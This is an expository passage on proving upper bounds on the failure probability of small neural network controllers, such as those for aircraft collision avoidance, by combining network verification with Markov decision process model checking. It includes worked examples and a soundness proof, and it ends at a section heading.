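# Probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers from network verification and Markov decision process model checking

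## Neural network controllers, random dynamics and the probability of failure

A probabilistic safety guarantee for a neural network controller is a proven upper limit on the probability that the system it controls will reach a failure, such as a collision or a fall. The controller is a trained neural network that takes numbers describing the current situation as input and outputs an action. Researchers have trained such networks to balance poles, steer vehicles and advise pilots. It is hard to predict from a network's weights what it will do on untested inputs, and its surroundings are partly random, so a guarantee has to account for both difficulties.

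Much of the work began with aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise a pilot how to manoeuvre when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its logic is stored in a numeric table so large that it is difficult to fit in the memory of certified avionics. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe VerticalCAS, an open-source imitation that advises climbs and descents. They trained nine small networks to replace its table, which reduced storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB. The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Some of the remaining differences may be harmless, but this needs to be proved.

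### States, actions and the closed loop

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In VerticalCAS, it holds the altitude difference between the two aircraft, their vertical rates, the seconds until they lose horizontal separation, and the system's last advisory. An action is a command the controller can give. VerticalCAS has nine, including "do not climb" and "clear of conflict" (no alert). The controller, also called a policy, is a function $\pi$ that assigns one action $\pi(s)$ to every state $s$.

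The dynamics model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. This model is an assumption about the world, and every probability derived later holds only under it. The randomness can come from other agents, such as an intruder that may climb, descend or stay level. It can also come from the hardware. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) considers actuators that sometimes ignore a command or carry it out twice. The controller and system form a closed loop, because each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action.

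The dynamics model must have the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. Whether a model has this property depends partly on what the state includes. If a pilot is still carrying out the last advisory, for example, the aircraft's next movement depends on that earlier advisory. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, model a short delay of this sort, which is possible because their state variables include the previous advisory.

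Once the controller is fixed, the network gives the same action every time the system is in state $s$, so the probability of moving to state $s'$ is $T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))$. Because this probability depends only on the current state, and not on earlier ones, the closed loop is a Markov process. Each starting state therefore has a definite probability of ending in failure within a given time, even if its value is unknown.

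### The probability of failure within k steps

Let $B$ be the failure set, the states that the system must not reach, and let $P_k(s)$ be the probability that the closed loop, started in $s$, enters $B$ within $k$ time steps. The number $k$ is the horizon. Bacci and Parker compute this probability by a recursion, which in the present notation reads

$$
P_k(s)=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } s\in B,\\
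0 & \text{if } s\notin B \text{ and } k=0,\\
\displaystyle\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,P_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The first two lines cover the cases in which the system has already failed or has run out of time. The third line averages the probability of failing in the remaining $k-1$ steps over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. The Markov property justifies this, since a system that has arrived in $s'$ behaves like one that started there. The average can be written as a sum because both papers assume that an action has finitely many possible outcomes. To compute the probability of ever reaching $B$, Katz and colleagues use the same recursion without the step counter. In their aircraft model, the countdown to the loss of horizontal separation starts at 40 seconds at most and falls by one each second, so the horizon is finite there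 too.

They explain their method with a toy problem they call a slippery continuum world. An agent moves about a square and can be at any point in it, not just the centre of a grid cell. Its goal is in the upper right corner, and there is a pit in the middle. The controller can command a move up, down, left or right. Because the ground is slippery, the agent moves one unit in the intended direction with probability 70%, and one unit in each of the other three directions with probability 10%.

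To work through an example by hand, suppose the pit covers the square between 4 and 6 on both axes, and the agent stands at (3.5, 4.5), just to the left of it. Suppose also that the controller outputs "up" here and at the neighbouring points, so that the agent gets past the pit before turning right. Within one step, the agent can fall in only by slipping to the right, so $P_1 = 0.1$. To calculate the two-step probability, we need the one-step probability from each point where the agent could land.

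| Actual move | Probability | Landing point | Probability of the pit within one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.7 | (3.5, 5.5) | 0.1 |
| right | 0.1 | (4.5, 4.5), in the pit | 1 |
| left | 0.1 | (2.5, 4.5) | 0 |
| down | 0.1 | (3.5, 3.5) | 0 |

The first landing point is still beside the pit, so a slip to the right is fatal there as well. From the last two, no single move reaches the pit. The recursion gives

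$$P_2 = 0.7\cdot 0.1 + 0.1\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot 0 = 0.17 .$$

The same method works for longer horizons. If one ignores the outer walls, an agent that starts at a given point can occupy at most 3,281 different points within 40 moves, which a computer can process immediately. Bacci and Parker observe more generally that, for one starting state and a finite horizon, the problem reduces to a finite Markov chain. A safety claim is harder to establish because it has to cover a whole region, which contains infinitely many starting states. Even two starting points very close together can receive different actions from the network and follow different paths from then on. Simulation can't cover the whole region either, because it tries only finitely many starting points.

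### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a network's outputs satisfy a given property for every input in a given region. It either finds a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the property, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. An early verifier, *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, was tested on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns to the left or right. Two of the properties concerned an intruder directly ahead and required that the network never answer "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved each of them on all 42 networks to which that property applied.

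This result covers every input in the region, which no number of test flights could do, but it applies only to a single instant and doesn't establish what happens in the following second. An alert can be any of four turns, so a network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" would satisfy the property at every moment while keeping the aircraft on roughly its old course. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks" for this reason.

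A designer-written property can also be too strict. *Reluplex* found counterexamples on 35 networks to the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated action when the intruder is distant and slow. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable. It reflects the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Whether a network satisfies such a property therefore does not by itself show whether it is safe. Identifying dangerous outputs requires following their consequences through the dynamics.

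### Set-based reachability and its yes-or-no verdict

The first closed-loop proofs used sets. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the state space into cells, small regions (here boxes) that the analysis treats as single units. For each cell, the verifier checks each possible action and adds it to the cell's action set if it cannot rule the action out for every state in the cell. The analysis then assumes that any action in the set could occur anywhere in the cell. This is an overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the real controller does and possibly some things it never does.

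The method then starts with the set of cells in which the system might begin. For each cell and each action in that cell's action set, it computes the region the system could occupy one step later, allowing for errors in the dynamics, and marks every cell that overlaps this region. The marked cells form the next set, and the procedure repeats. If no set overlaps the failure set, the system is safe.

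Julian and Kochenderfer applied this to an early VerticalCAS with an intruder in level flight. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The state space had 3.65 million cells, and the verifier took 175 CPU-hours to compute the action sets. The starting set contained every cell with 40 seconds to go and no alert in force. The reachable sets never entered the NMAC region, which proves that no collision can occur provided the pilot's acceleration stays within the assumed limits. Those limits were a quarter to a third of $g$ for four of the eight alerts. For the other four, which tell the pilot to strengthen a climb or descent, the model fixed the acceleration at a third of $g$.

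The proof is sensitive to those limits. When the pilot was allowed to accelerate at up to $g/2$, the reachable set overlapped the NMAC region and the guarantee no longer held. A pilot delay of up to three seconds had the same effect. For example, the system advises a descent, but the pilot responds late and climbs past the intruder's altitude. The system then reverses its advice, and the pilot, late again, begins the descent. If this continues, the aircraft could collide. A rule against reversing the advice more than once restored the proof. Without that rule, safety could not be guaranteed, and the analysis could not express how likely a pilot is to respond this late every time.

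The slippery world shows the weakness of set-based reachability more clearly. From (1.5, 4.5), three consecutive moves to the right end in the pit. Each move has a probability of at least 10% whatever action the controller chooses, so the agent falls in with a probability of at least 0.1%. Set-based reachability therefore marks the pit as reachable, just as it would if the agent fell in half the time. No controller could change this result from that point, because slips alone can lead to the pit. Katz and colleagues' main objection to the method is that it counts a system as unsafe even when the probability of reaching an unsafe state is extremely low.

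Julian and Kochenderfer argue that failures in critical systems must not occur even with low probability, and that this calls for firm bounds on every disturbance. Where such bounds exist, a proof that failure is impossible is worth more than any probability. Often they do not exist, or hold only if they are so wide that the proof fails. A failed proof does not show that an accident can happen, since the overlap may result from the overapproximation. In a second test problem, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, their method could guarantee success only up to half the level of disturbance that the car survived in worst-case simulations.

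### What a Markov decision process adds

The alternative is to calculate how probable a failure is, which control theorists had already done under the name of stochastic reachability. *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber Physical Systems* explains that this method gives the probability of a failure, whereas older analyses determine only whether one may occur. For a neural network controller, the recursion for $P_k$ would give this probability if the action at every state were known. However, the verifier provides only an action set for each cell, without the probability of each action when the set contains more than one.

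A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent both kinds of uncertainty. Each state offers an open choice between several probability distributions, and the next state is drawn at random from the chosen one. Katoen, in *Reachability Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a Markov chain is the special case in which every state has only one distribution. In reinforcement learning, the choices belong to the agent, which tries to make them as well as possible, and the designers of ACAS X used MDPs in this way to compute their table. In a safety analysis of a finished network, the choices instead represent what is unknown, and the analysis assumes the worst ones. Bacci and Parker number the choices in their MDP instead of naming them after actions, mainly to avoid confusion between these two uses.

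The calculation by hand shows the effect. Suppose that the point (3.5, 5.5) lies in a cell that stretches above the top edge of the pit, where the controller rightly orders "right". The verifier then returns the action set {up, right} for the whole cell. The true action at (3.5, 5.5) is still "up", but the analysis has to allow for "right", which would send the agent into the pit with probability 0.7. Taking the worse of the two changes the result for the starting point to

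$$0.7\cdot 0.7 + 0.1\cdot 1 = 0.59 .$$

The true probability of failure is 0.17, so 0.59 is a correct but loose upper limit. Such a limit is called a failure bound, and a method is sound if, under its assumptions, its bounds are never below the true value. A smaller cell around the point, with "up" as its only action, would lower the bound to 0.17.

### The method and its origin

The method first divides the state space into cells and uses a verifier to find each cell's action set. It then builds an MDP whose states are the cells, whose choices cover the actions in each set, and whose probabilities come from the dynamics model. Next it computes the maximum probability of reaching the failure set over all ways of resolving the choices, which is an upper bound on the probability of failure from every state in the starting cell. Where the bound is too high to be useful, the method splits cells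 and repeats the calculation.

Bacci and Parker published the idea first, in 2020, as an algorithm called MOSAIC. Their randomness comes from faults in executing the controller's actions, and they build the MDP outwards from the starting region, only as far as the horizon requires. They tested it on two standard control problems, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum. Katz and colleagues published their work on the aircraft networks in 2021, without citing the earlier paper. They cover the whole state space with cells before calculating probabilities, and their randomness comes from how the two aircraft accelerate.

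## Finding every action the network can take in a region of states

The failure bound depends on the action set of each cell, so the first step is to list every action the controller might take somewhere in the cell. The networks considered here compute a score for every action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. In the aircraft controller of Katz and colleagues, each network has four inputs, five hidden layers of 25 units, and nine outputs, which are the scores for the nine advisories. The controller uses a separate network for each of the nine possible previous advisories, so the previous advisory is not an input.

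A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it is on when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the scores are linear functions of the network's inputs and are easy to compare. But 125 units allow up to $2^{125}$ on-off patterns, too many to check one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds on the scores that hold for the whole cell.

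### Pushing a box through a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, two ReLUs, and scores for the actions "up" and "right":

$$
h_1=\max(0,\,x+y),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-y),\qquad \text{up}=h_1,\qquad \text{right}=h_2+1 .
$$

At the point (3, 1), the units output 4 and 2. "Up" scores 4 and "right" scores 3, so the controller goes up.

Interval arithmetic can handle a whole cell, such as the box $[1,2]\times[2,3]$, where $x$ is between 1 and 2 and $y$ is between 2 and 3. It works through the network one operation at a time, keeping only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. The lowest value of a sum is the sum of the lowest values. The lowest value of a difference is the lowest value of the first term minus the highest value of the second. Here $x+y$ lies between 3 and 5, and $x-y$ lies between −2 and 0, so $h_2$ is zero throughout the cell. "Up" therefore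 scores at least 3 everywhere in the cell, while "right" scores exactly 1. This proves that the network always chooses "up" there, so the action set is {up}.

For the cell $[2,4]\times[1,2]$, the same steps give a range of 3 to 6 for "up" and 1 to 4 for "right". "Up" scores higher than "right" throughout the cell, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this because the ranges overlap. "Up" has its lowest score, 3, at (2, 1), while "right" has its highest score, 4, at (4, 1), where "up" scores 5. Both limits are correct, but comparing them combines values from two different states.

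### Tighter limits on the scores

Intervals are loose because they do not record how a quantity depends on the inputs. In the example, both scores grow with $x$, and the growth cancels when one compares them. Symbolic bound propagation keeps this information. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced a verifier of this kind, ReluVal. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, ReluVal works through the network layer by layer and gives each unit a lower and an upper limit that are themselves formulas in the network's inputs. In the cell $[2,4]\times[1,2]$, both ReLUs are on, so the margin of "up" over "right" is

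$$
(x+y)-(x-y+1)=2y-1 .
$$

Since $y$ is at least 1 in this cell, the margin is at least 1 and the network always chooses "up". ReluVal does not use the general constraint solvers that earlier verifiers such as Reluplex relied on, and its developers found it 200 times faster on average than the solver-based tools of the time. Katz and colleagues chose it because it was fast on their aircraft networks.

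The formulas are exact only if every ReLU stays on or stays off throughout the cell. In $[1,3]\times[1,2]$, $x-y$ runs from −1 to 2, so $h_2$ is on in one part of the cell and off in the other, and no single linear formula describes it. If the verifier keeps only the range of $h_2$, which is 0 to 2, it again loses the dependence on $x$ and $y$, and the proof fails.

Bacci and Parker handle such units with Planet, a method that Ehlers published in 2017. It encloses the unit between straight lines. If the sum $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the output $h$ of the ReLU satisfies

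$$
h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.
$$

On a graph, these three lines form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. With $l=-1$ and $u=2$, the upper line gives $h_2\le\tfrac23(x-y+1)$, and therefore

$$
\text{up}-\text{right}\;\ge\; x+y-1-\tfrac23(x-y+1)=\tfrac13\,(x+5y-5).
$$

The right-hand side is smallest at the corner (1, 1), where it equals 1/3. This is positive, so "up" wins throughout this cell too. The table shows the lower bound on the margin that each technique proves in three cells. A positive bound proves that "up" wins everywhere in the cell.

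| Cell | Intervals | Formulas, with plain ranges for undecided ReLUs | Formulas with the triangle | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[2,4]\times[1,2]$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $[1,3]\times[1,2]$ | −1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| $[1,3]\times[1,4]$ | −1 | −1 | −1/5 | 1 |

In the tallest cell, $x-y$ covers a wider range, so the triangle is larger and even this proof fails. Branch and bound divides the problem into parts and calculates new bounds for each. If the verifier cuts the cell at $y=2.5$, the triangle guarantees a margin of 1/7 in the lower half and 16/7 in the upper half, so the proof covers the whole cell. The verifier can also divide the problem by the state of the ReLU. The margin is $2y-1$ where $h_2$ is on and $x+y-1$ where it is off, and both are at least 1 in this cell. A verifier can in principle reach an exact answer by branching on every undecided ReLU, but the number of cases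 may double with each unit.

### The one requirement

For the failure bound to be sound, the action set $A_c$ of a cell $c$ needs a single property:

$$
\{\pi(s) : s\in c\}\subseteq A_c .
$$

The set must contain every action that the controller takes anywhere in the cell. Extra actions can only raise the maximum over the set, so they do not affect soundness.

The verifier therefore has to check, for each action, whether any state in the cell gives it a score at least as high as all the others. (Counting ties makes the result independent of how the software breaks them.) The verifier drops the action only if it proves that no such state exists. It keeps the action if it finds such a state, runs out of time, or has bounds too loose to decide. Even plain interval arithmetic is enough for a sound failure bound. For the cell $[2,4]\times[1,2]$, it would return {up, right} where the true set is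 {up}, which would make the failure bound higher but still valid.

With nine advisories, a verifier that compares actions only in pairs can also overestimate the set of actions the network can take. It rules out an action if one other action beats it everywhere in the cell. But if different actions beat it in different parts that together cover the cell, the verifier keeps it even though the network never takes it there.

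A false proof is the dangerous error because it removes an action that the controller does take. The computed probability of failure may then be lower than the true one, with no sign that anything is wrong. Evaluating the network at many points cannot replace the proof, because an action that appears at none of them may still occur elsewhere in the region.

### Adaptive verification

A grid of equally small cells would waste most of its queries deep inside regions where the action never changes. Extra actions enter the analysis mainly along the decision boundaries, where the controller switches from one action to another. Katz and colleagues therefore try to minimise the volume of the cells that have several possible actions. Their algorithm, adaptive verification, works as follows:

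1. Start a list with one cell that covers the whole input space.
2. Take a cell from the list and run the verifier to obtain its action set.
3. If the set contains several actions and the cell is larger than a minimum size, split the cell and add the parts to the list. Otherwise, store the cell with its action set.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

Each part lies inside the cell it came from, so after a split the verifier needs to check only the actions it hasn't ruled out for the larger cell. The user can stop early, because the cells cover the whole space at every stage and an unfinished partition is only coarser. A smaller minimum cell size narrows the band of cells with several actions but can't remove it, since the network takes both actions in any cell that a decision boundary crosses, however small the cell is.

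Katz and colleagues tested two ways of splitting. "All split" halves the cell along every dimension, so a two-dimensional cell becomes four cells and a four-dimensional cell becomes sixteen. "Informed split" first evaluates the network at the corners of the cell, which takes much less computation than a call to the verifier. If two corners give different actions, the verifier would return more than one action, so the algorithm splits the cell without running it. The algorithm does not split along a dimension if neighbouring corners always agree along it.

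To see the difference in the small network, suppose the space is the square $[1,5]\times[0,4]$, the minimum side length is 1, and the verifier returns exact action sets. The decision boundary in this square is the line $y=1/2$. The network selects "right" below the line and "up" above it.

With all split, the verifier first reports both actions for the whole square, so the algorithm splits it into four squares of side 2. The upper two have the action set {up}. The lower two contain the boundary, so the algorithm splits each into four squares of side 1. With informed split, the lower corners of the initial square give "right" and the upper corners give "up". Because the actions differ only in the vertical direction, the algorithm cuts the square into an upper and a lower half without calling the verifier. All the corners of the upper half give "up", but the interior might not, so the verifier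 has to check it. The algorithm splits the lower half in the same way, into two strips of height 1.

| | All split | Informed split |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the verifier | 13 | 3 |
| Cells in the final partition | 10 | 3 |
| Total area of the cells with both actions | 4 | 4 |

The overapproximation covers the same area in both cases, but informed split uses fewer calls and leaves fewer cells for the later calculation. The reduction is largest when a boundary runs parallel to an axis. When a boundary is diagonal, the corners differ in both directions, so the two strategies cut the cell in the same way. Informed split was also faster on the aircraft networks. However, the number of corners doubles with each additional input, so Katz and colleagues recommend other ways of choosing the cut when a controller has many inputs.

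Using larger cells reduces their number, but a query about a larger cell tends to be harder because more ReLUs are undecided in it.

### An output layer whose sign identifies the action

Bacci and Parker obtain the same information by adding a layer to the end of the network. For a given action $a$, this action layer produces a single number that is negative where the controller chooses $a$ and positive where it does not. One function with this property is

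$$
g_a(s)=\max_{b\ne a}\,\text{score}_b(s)-\text{score}_a(s),
$$

the best rival's score minus the score of $a$. ReLUs can compute it, since $\max(p,q)=p+\max(0,q-p)$, so the extended network is still one that the verifier can handle. In the small network, $g_{\text{up}}$ is simply the score of "right" minus the score of "up".

The algorithm then uses Planet's triangles to calculate a lower and an upper limit for $g_a$ over a box. The controller chooses $a$ everywhere in the box if the upper limit is negative, and nowhere in it if the lower limit is positive. If zero lies between the limits, the algorithm halves the box across its longest side and repeats the calculation on each half. It must classify every box, so it keeps them all and uses only their local limits, whereas ordinary branch and bound looks for the minimum of a function and discards every box that cannot contain it.

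The result is more detailed than an action set. Katz and colleagues assume that any action in the set could occur anywhere in the cell. In the strip $[1,5]\times[0,1]$ of the example, this means that the agent might go right even at the very top, where the controller always goes up. Bacci and Parker instead divide the strip into boxes above the boundary, where the action is "up", and boxes below it, where the action is "right". Each action then applies only where the controller takes it, which narrows down where the system can be one step later, but the analysis has to manage more boxes. Bacci and Parker store the boxes in a spatial index so that the algorithm analyses only areas it has not visited before.

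Their algorithm stops splitting boxes at a given precision, which usually leaves a thin layer of undecided boxes around the boundary. The pseudocode returns only the boxes where the controller always chooses $a$ and those where it never does. For the bound to be sound, the analysis must also include the undecided boxes, with every action still possible in them.

### What current verifiers can handle

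Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven teams took part with thirteen tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits of the kind described above with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The table gives the results of the best tool on some of the problem sets.

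| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters in the network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Control tasks, with the dynamics built into the network | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
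| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu networks, on which Reluplex was tested, most closely resemble the controllers in this method. In the original experiments, some of these proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within the 116-second limit. Branching accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes optimised linear bounds without branching, proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

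In the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from one tool, Agate, in which a late bug corrupted the counterexamples. A false counterexample would only keep an action in the set that could have been removed. SobolBox, however, can report that a property holds after estimating the range of the outputs from sampled points. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", so they cannot justify removing an action.

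Other false proofs may go unnoticed. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a set of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The set's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the set is a poor test of whether ACT's proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would help with such bugs. Rounding errors also cause false proofs.

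For controllers with few inputs, the main gain is a wider choice of networks, because a designer no longer has to keep the controller tiny for a verifier to analyse it. The smallest image generator in the table has more than a hundred times as many parameters as one of Katz and colleagues' networks, which have about 3,000 each. The generators, some of which are transformers, have only five inputs each. Problems with few inputs can still be hard, however. One set concerned the stability of a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and a network of only 275 parameters. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and the next best solved nine.

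The competition measures success on individual problems, whereas a partition requires an answer for every cell. Julian and Kochenderfer used 175 CPU-hours for 3.65 million cells, or 0.17 seconds per cell. In the 2026 competition, the tools needed between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds for even a trivial network, mostly to start up. Using them on a partition therefore requires loading the network once and checking many cells in one run.

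The results on images do not carry over either, because they cover only slight changes to each pixel of a single picture. An action set for every cell would require boxes that cover all possible pictures. Katz and colleagues expect their method to work best for controllers that take a few physical quantities as input, such as altitude and vertical speed, and not to scale to images. Faster verifiers do not change this, because the obstacle is the number of cells.

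## Building the Markov decision process and bounding the failure probability

The analysis turns the action sets into a failure bound by computing which cells the system can reach from each cell in one time step, then propagating failure probabilities backwards from the failure set. All states in a cell share one bound, so it must be high enough for the state most likely to fail.

### From a cell to its landing cells

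Katz and colleagues assume that each action $a$ in a cell $c$'s action set $A_c$ has finitely many outcomes and that outcome $i$ occurs with a known probability $p_i(a)$. In the slippery world, the outcomes are the four possible moves. The aircraft model has nine outcomes, because each of the two aircraft has three possible accelerations in any second. The intruder accelerates upwards at $g/8$, downwards at $g/8$ or not at all, each with probability 1/3. An aircraft whose last advisory was to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more accelerates downwards at $g/3$ with probability 50% and at $g/2$ with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases it accelerates upwards at $g/3$, which allows for a pilot who does the opposite of the advisory.

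For each outcome, the analysis computes a landing region that contains the next state of every state in $c$. The landing cells $L_i(c,a)$ are the cells that overlap this region. In the slippery world, a grid of unit squares would give one landing cell per outcome, because a move of one unit carries each square exactly onto its neighbour.

In most systems, a single outcome can lead from one cell to several. In the aircraft model, the altitude difference after one second is the old difference, plus the intruder's vertical rate, minus the own aircraft's vertical rate, plus a term that depends only on the accelerations. One cell in Katz and colleagues' partition covers 7.81 ft of altitude difference, 0.79 ft/s of the intruder's rate and 0.78 ft/s of the own aircraft's rate. After one second, a single outcome can therefore produce altitude differences spanning 7.81 + 0.79 + 0.78 = 9.38 ft. A cell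 7.81 ft tall cannot contain this range, so each outcome has at least two landing cells unless the neighbouring cells are taller.

### The worst-case update

The system lands in only one of these cells, but which one depends on where in $c$ it started. The analysis therefore assigns the whole probability of the outcome to the landing cell with the highest failure probability. It adds up these contributions for each action and keeps the highest total. Let $V_k(c)$ be the resulting bound on the probability of failure within $k$ steps from anywhere in $c$:

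$$
V_k(c)=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } c \text{ overlaps } B,\\
0 & \text{if } c \text{ does not overlap } B \text{ and } k=0,\\
\displaystyle\max_{a\in A_c}\ \sum_i p_i(a)\max_{c'\in L_i(c,a)} V_{k-1}(c') & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

This is the recursion for the true probability $P_k$ with two maxima added. It maximizes over actions because the analysis does not determine which action the controller takes at the actual state, and over landing cells because it does not determine where in the cell that state is. Katz and colleagues use the same update without the step counter.

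They illustrate the landing regions with one cell of the slippery world, where the highest values in the four regions are 0.00, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.02. Suppose these belong to the moves up, right, down and left, in that order. The table shows what each move contributes when the controller commands "up" and when it commands "right".

| Actual move | Highest value in the landing region | Contribution under "up" | Contribution under "right" |
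|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.00 | 0.7 · 0.00 = 0.000 | 0.1 · 0.00 = 0.000 |
| right | 0.13 | 0.1 · 0.13 = 0.013 | 0.7 · 0.13 = 0.091 |
| down | 0.13 | 0.1 · 0.13 = 0.013 | 0.1 · 0.13 = 0.013 |
| left | 0.02 | 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.002 | 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.002 |
| Total | | 0.028 | 0.106 |

If "up" is the only action in the set, the cell gets the value 0.028. If the set is {up, right}, the cell gets 0.106, even if the controller goes right only in a tiny corner of the cell.

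The lowest values in the four regions are 0.00, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.00. If every outcome landed in the most favourable cell, "up" would give 0.015. Not knowing the landing cell raises the result from 0.015 to 0.028, and not knowing the action raises it to 0.106.

### The choices belong to an adversary

Katz and colleagues include the maximum over landing cells in the transition model. The probability $T(c' \mid c,a)$ includes $p_i$ if $c'$ is the landing cell with the highest value for outcome $i$. The transition probabilities therefore depend on the values being computed, whereas in an ordinary MDP they are fixed in advance.

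The difficulty disappears if the landing cells become part of the choice. Let a choice in cell $c$ consist of an action $a$ from $A_c$ and one landing cell $c_i$ from $L_i(c,a)$ for each outcome. Under this choice, the system moves to $c_i$ with probability $p_i(a)$. These probabilities are fixed, so this is an ordinary MDP, and its maximum is the same as before:

$$
\max_{a,\,c_1,\dots,c_n}\ \sum_i p_i(a)\,V(c_i)\;=\;\max_{a}\ \sum_i p_i(a)\max_{c_i} V(c_i).
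$$

The two sides are equal because each landing cell appears in only one term of the sum, so one can maximise the terms separately. This also saves computation. If each of the four landing regions overlaps four cells, every action has $4^4 = 256$ combinations of landing cells, but a program doesn't have to list them. For each action, it looks up 16 values, finds the highest in each region and adds up four products.

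One can think of these choices as the moves of an adversary who wants the system to fail, so the "policy" that attains the maximum belongs to the adversary, not the controller. The adversary has more freedom than the real system. It may choose "up" on one visit to a cell and "right" on the next, even if the system is in the same state both times. It may also combine landing cells that no single starting state could produce. For example, it can place the agent as though it had started at the left edge of the cell if the agent moves up, and at the right edge if the agent moves down. The closed loop may therefore be unable to follow the maximising policy, so the policy does not necessarily describe a failure that could occur.

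### Why the bound holds

The claim is that $P_k(s)\le V_k(c)$ for every cell $c$, every state $s$ in $c$ and every number of steps $k$. The proof is by induction on $k$.

For $k=0$, the probability $P_0(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. If $s$ is in the failure set, then $c$ overlaps it, so $V_0(c)$ is also 1.

Now suppose the claim holds for $k-1$ steps. If $c$ overlaps the failure set, $V_k(c)=1$ and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let $a=\pi(s)$ be the action that the controller really takes in $s$, and let $s_i$ be the state that follows under outcome $i$. This state lies in one of the landing cells, so by assumption $P_{k-1}(s_i)$ is at most the value of that cell, and hence at most the highest value among the landing cells. Therefore

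$$
P_k(s)=\sum_i p_i(a)\,P_{k-1}(s_i)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i(a)\max_{c'\in L_i(c,a)}V_{k-1}(c')\;\le\;V_k(c).
$$

The last step holds because $a$ belongs to $A_c$, so the maximum over the action set is at least the sum for $a$. As $k$ grows, $P_k(s)$ rises towards the probability of ever failing, and $V_k(c)$ rises towards a limit $V(c)$, so $V(c)$ bounds that probability from above.

Bacci and Parker also use induction to prove the corresponding theorem for their own MDP, following an adversary that always makes the choice that fits the true state. Strictly, an adversary in the MDP has access only to the cell, not to the state inside it. Comparing the true probability directly with the maximum, as above, avoids this complication.

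The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. Every action set is complete. The last inequality fails if the verifier has wrongly removed the action that the controller takes in $s$.
2. The landing cells contain the next state for every starting state and every outcome. For linear dynamics such as the aircraft model, it is enough to calculate where the corners of the cell go, because a linear function takes its highest and lowest values there. A curved function such as a sine can peak between the corners, so the program needs a separate rule for its range.
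3. Each action has finitely many outcomes, and their probabilities are the same throughout the cell. In the aircraft model, they depend only on the previous advisory, which does not vary within a cell. A gust that becomes more likely with altitude would violate this assumption, and so would continuous noise. Both call for an extended model, such as an interval MDP.
4. States outside the covered region count as failures, unless the analysis shows that the system cannot reach them. The aircraft model covers vertical rates of up to 100 ft/s, and an aircraft that is already descending at that rate may accelerate downwards again. If the analysis simply dropped this outcome, part of the probability would go missing and the result could be too low. A designer can instead build a speed limit into the dynamics model, but the bound then applies only to aircraft that keep to the limit.

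Unnecessary landing cells, like unnecessary actions, can raise the bound but leave it valid.

Replacing both maxima with minima, and giving the value 1 only to cells that lie entirely inside the failure set, yields a lower bound on the true probability by the same argument. The gap between the upper and lower bounds would show the most that overapproximation could be adding to the upper bound. Bacci and Parker list such lower bounds as future work.

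### A fixed partition or a forward unfolding

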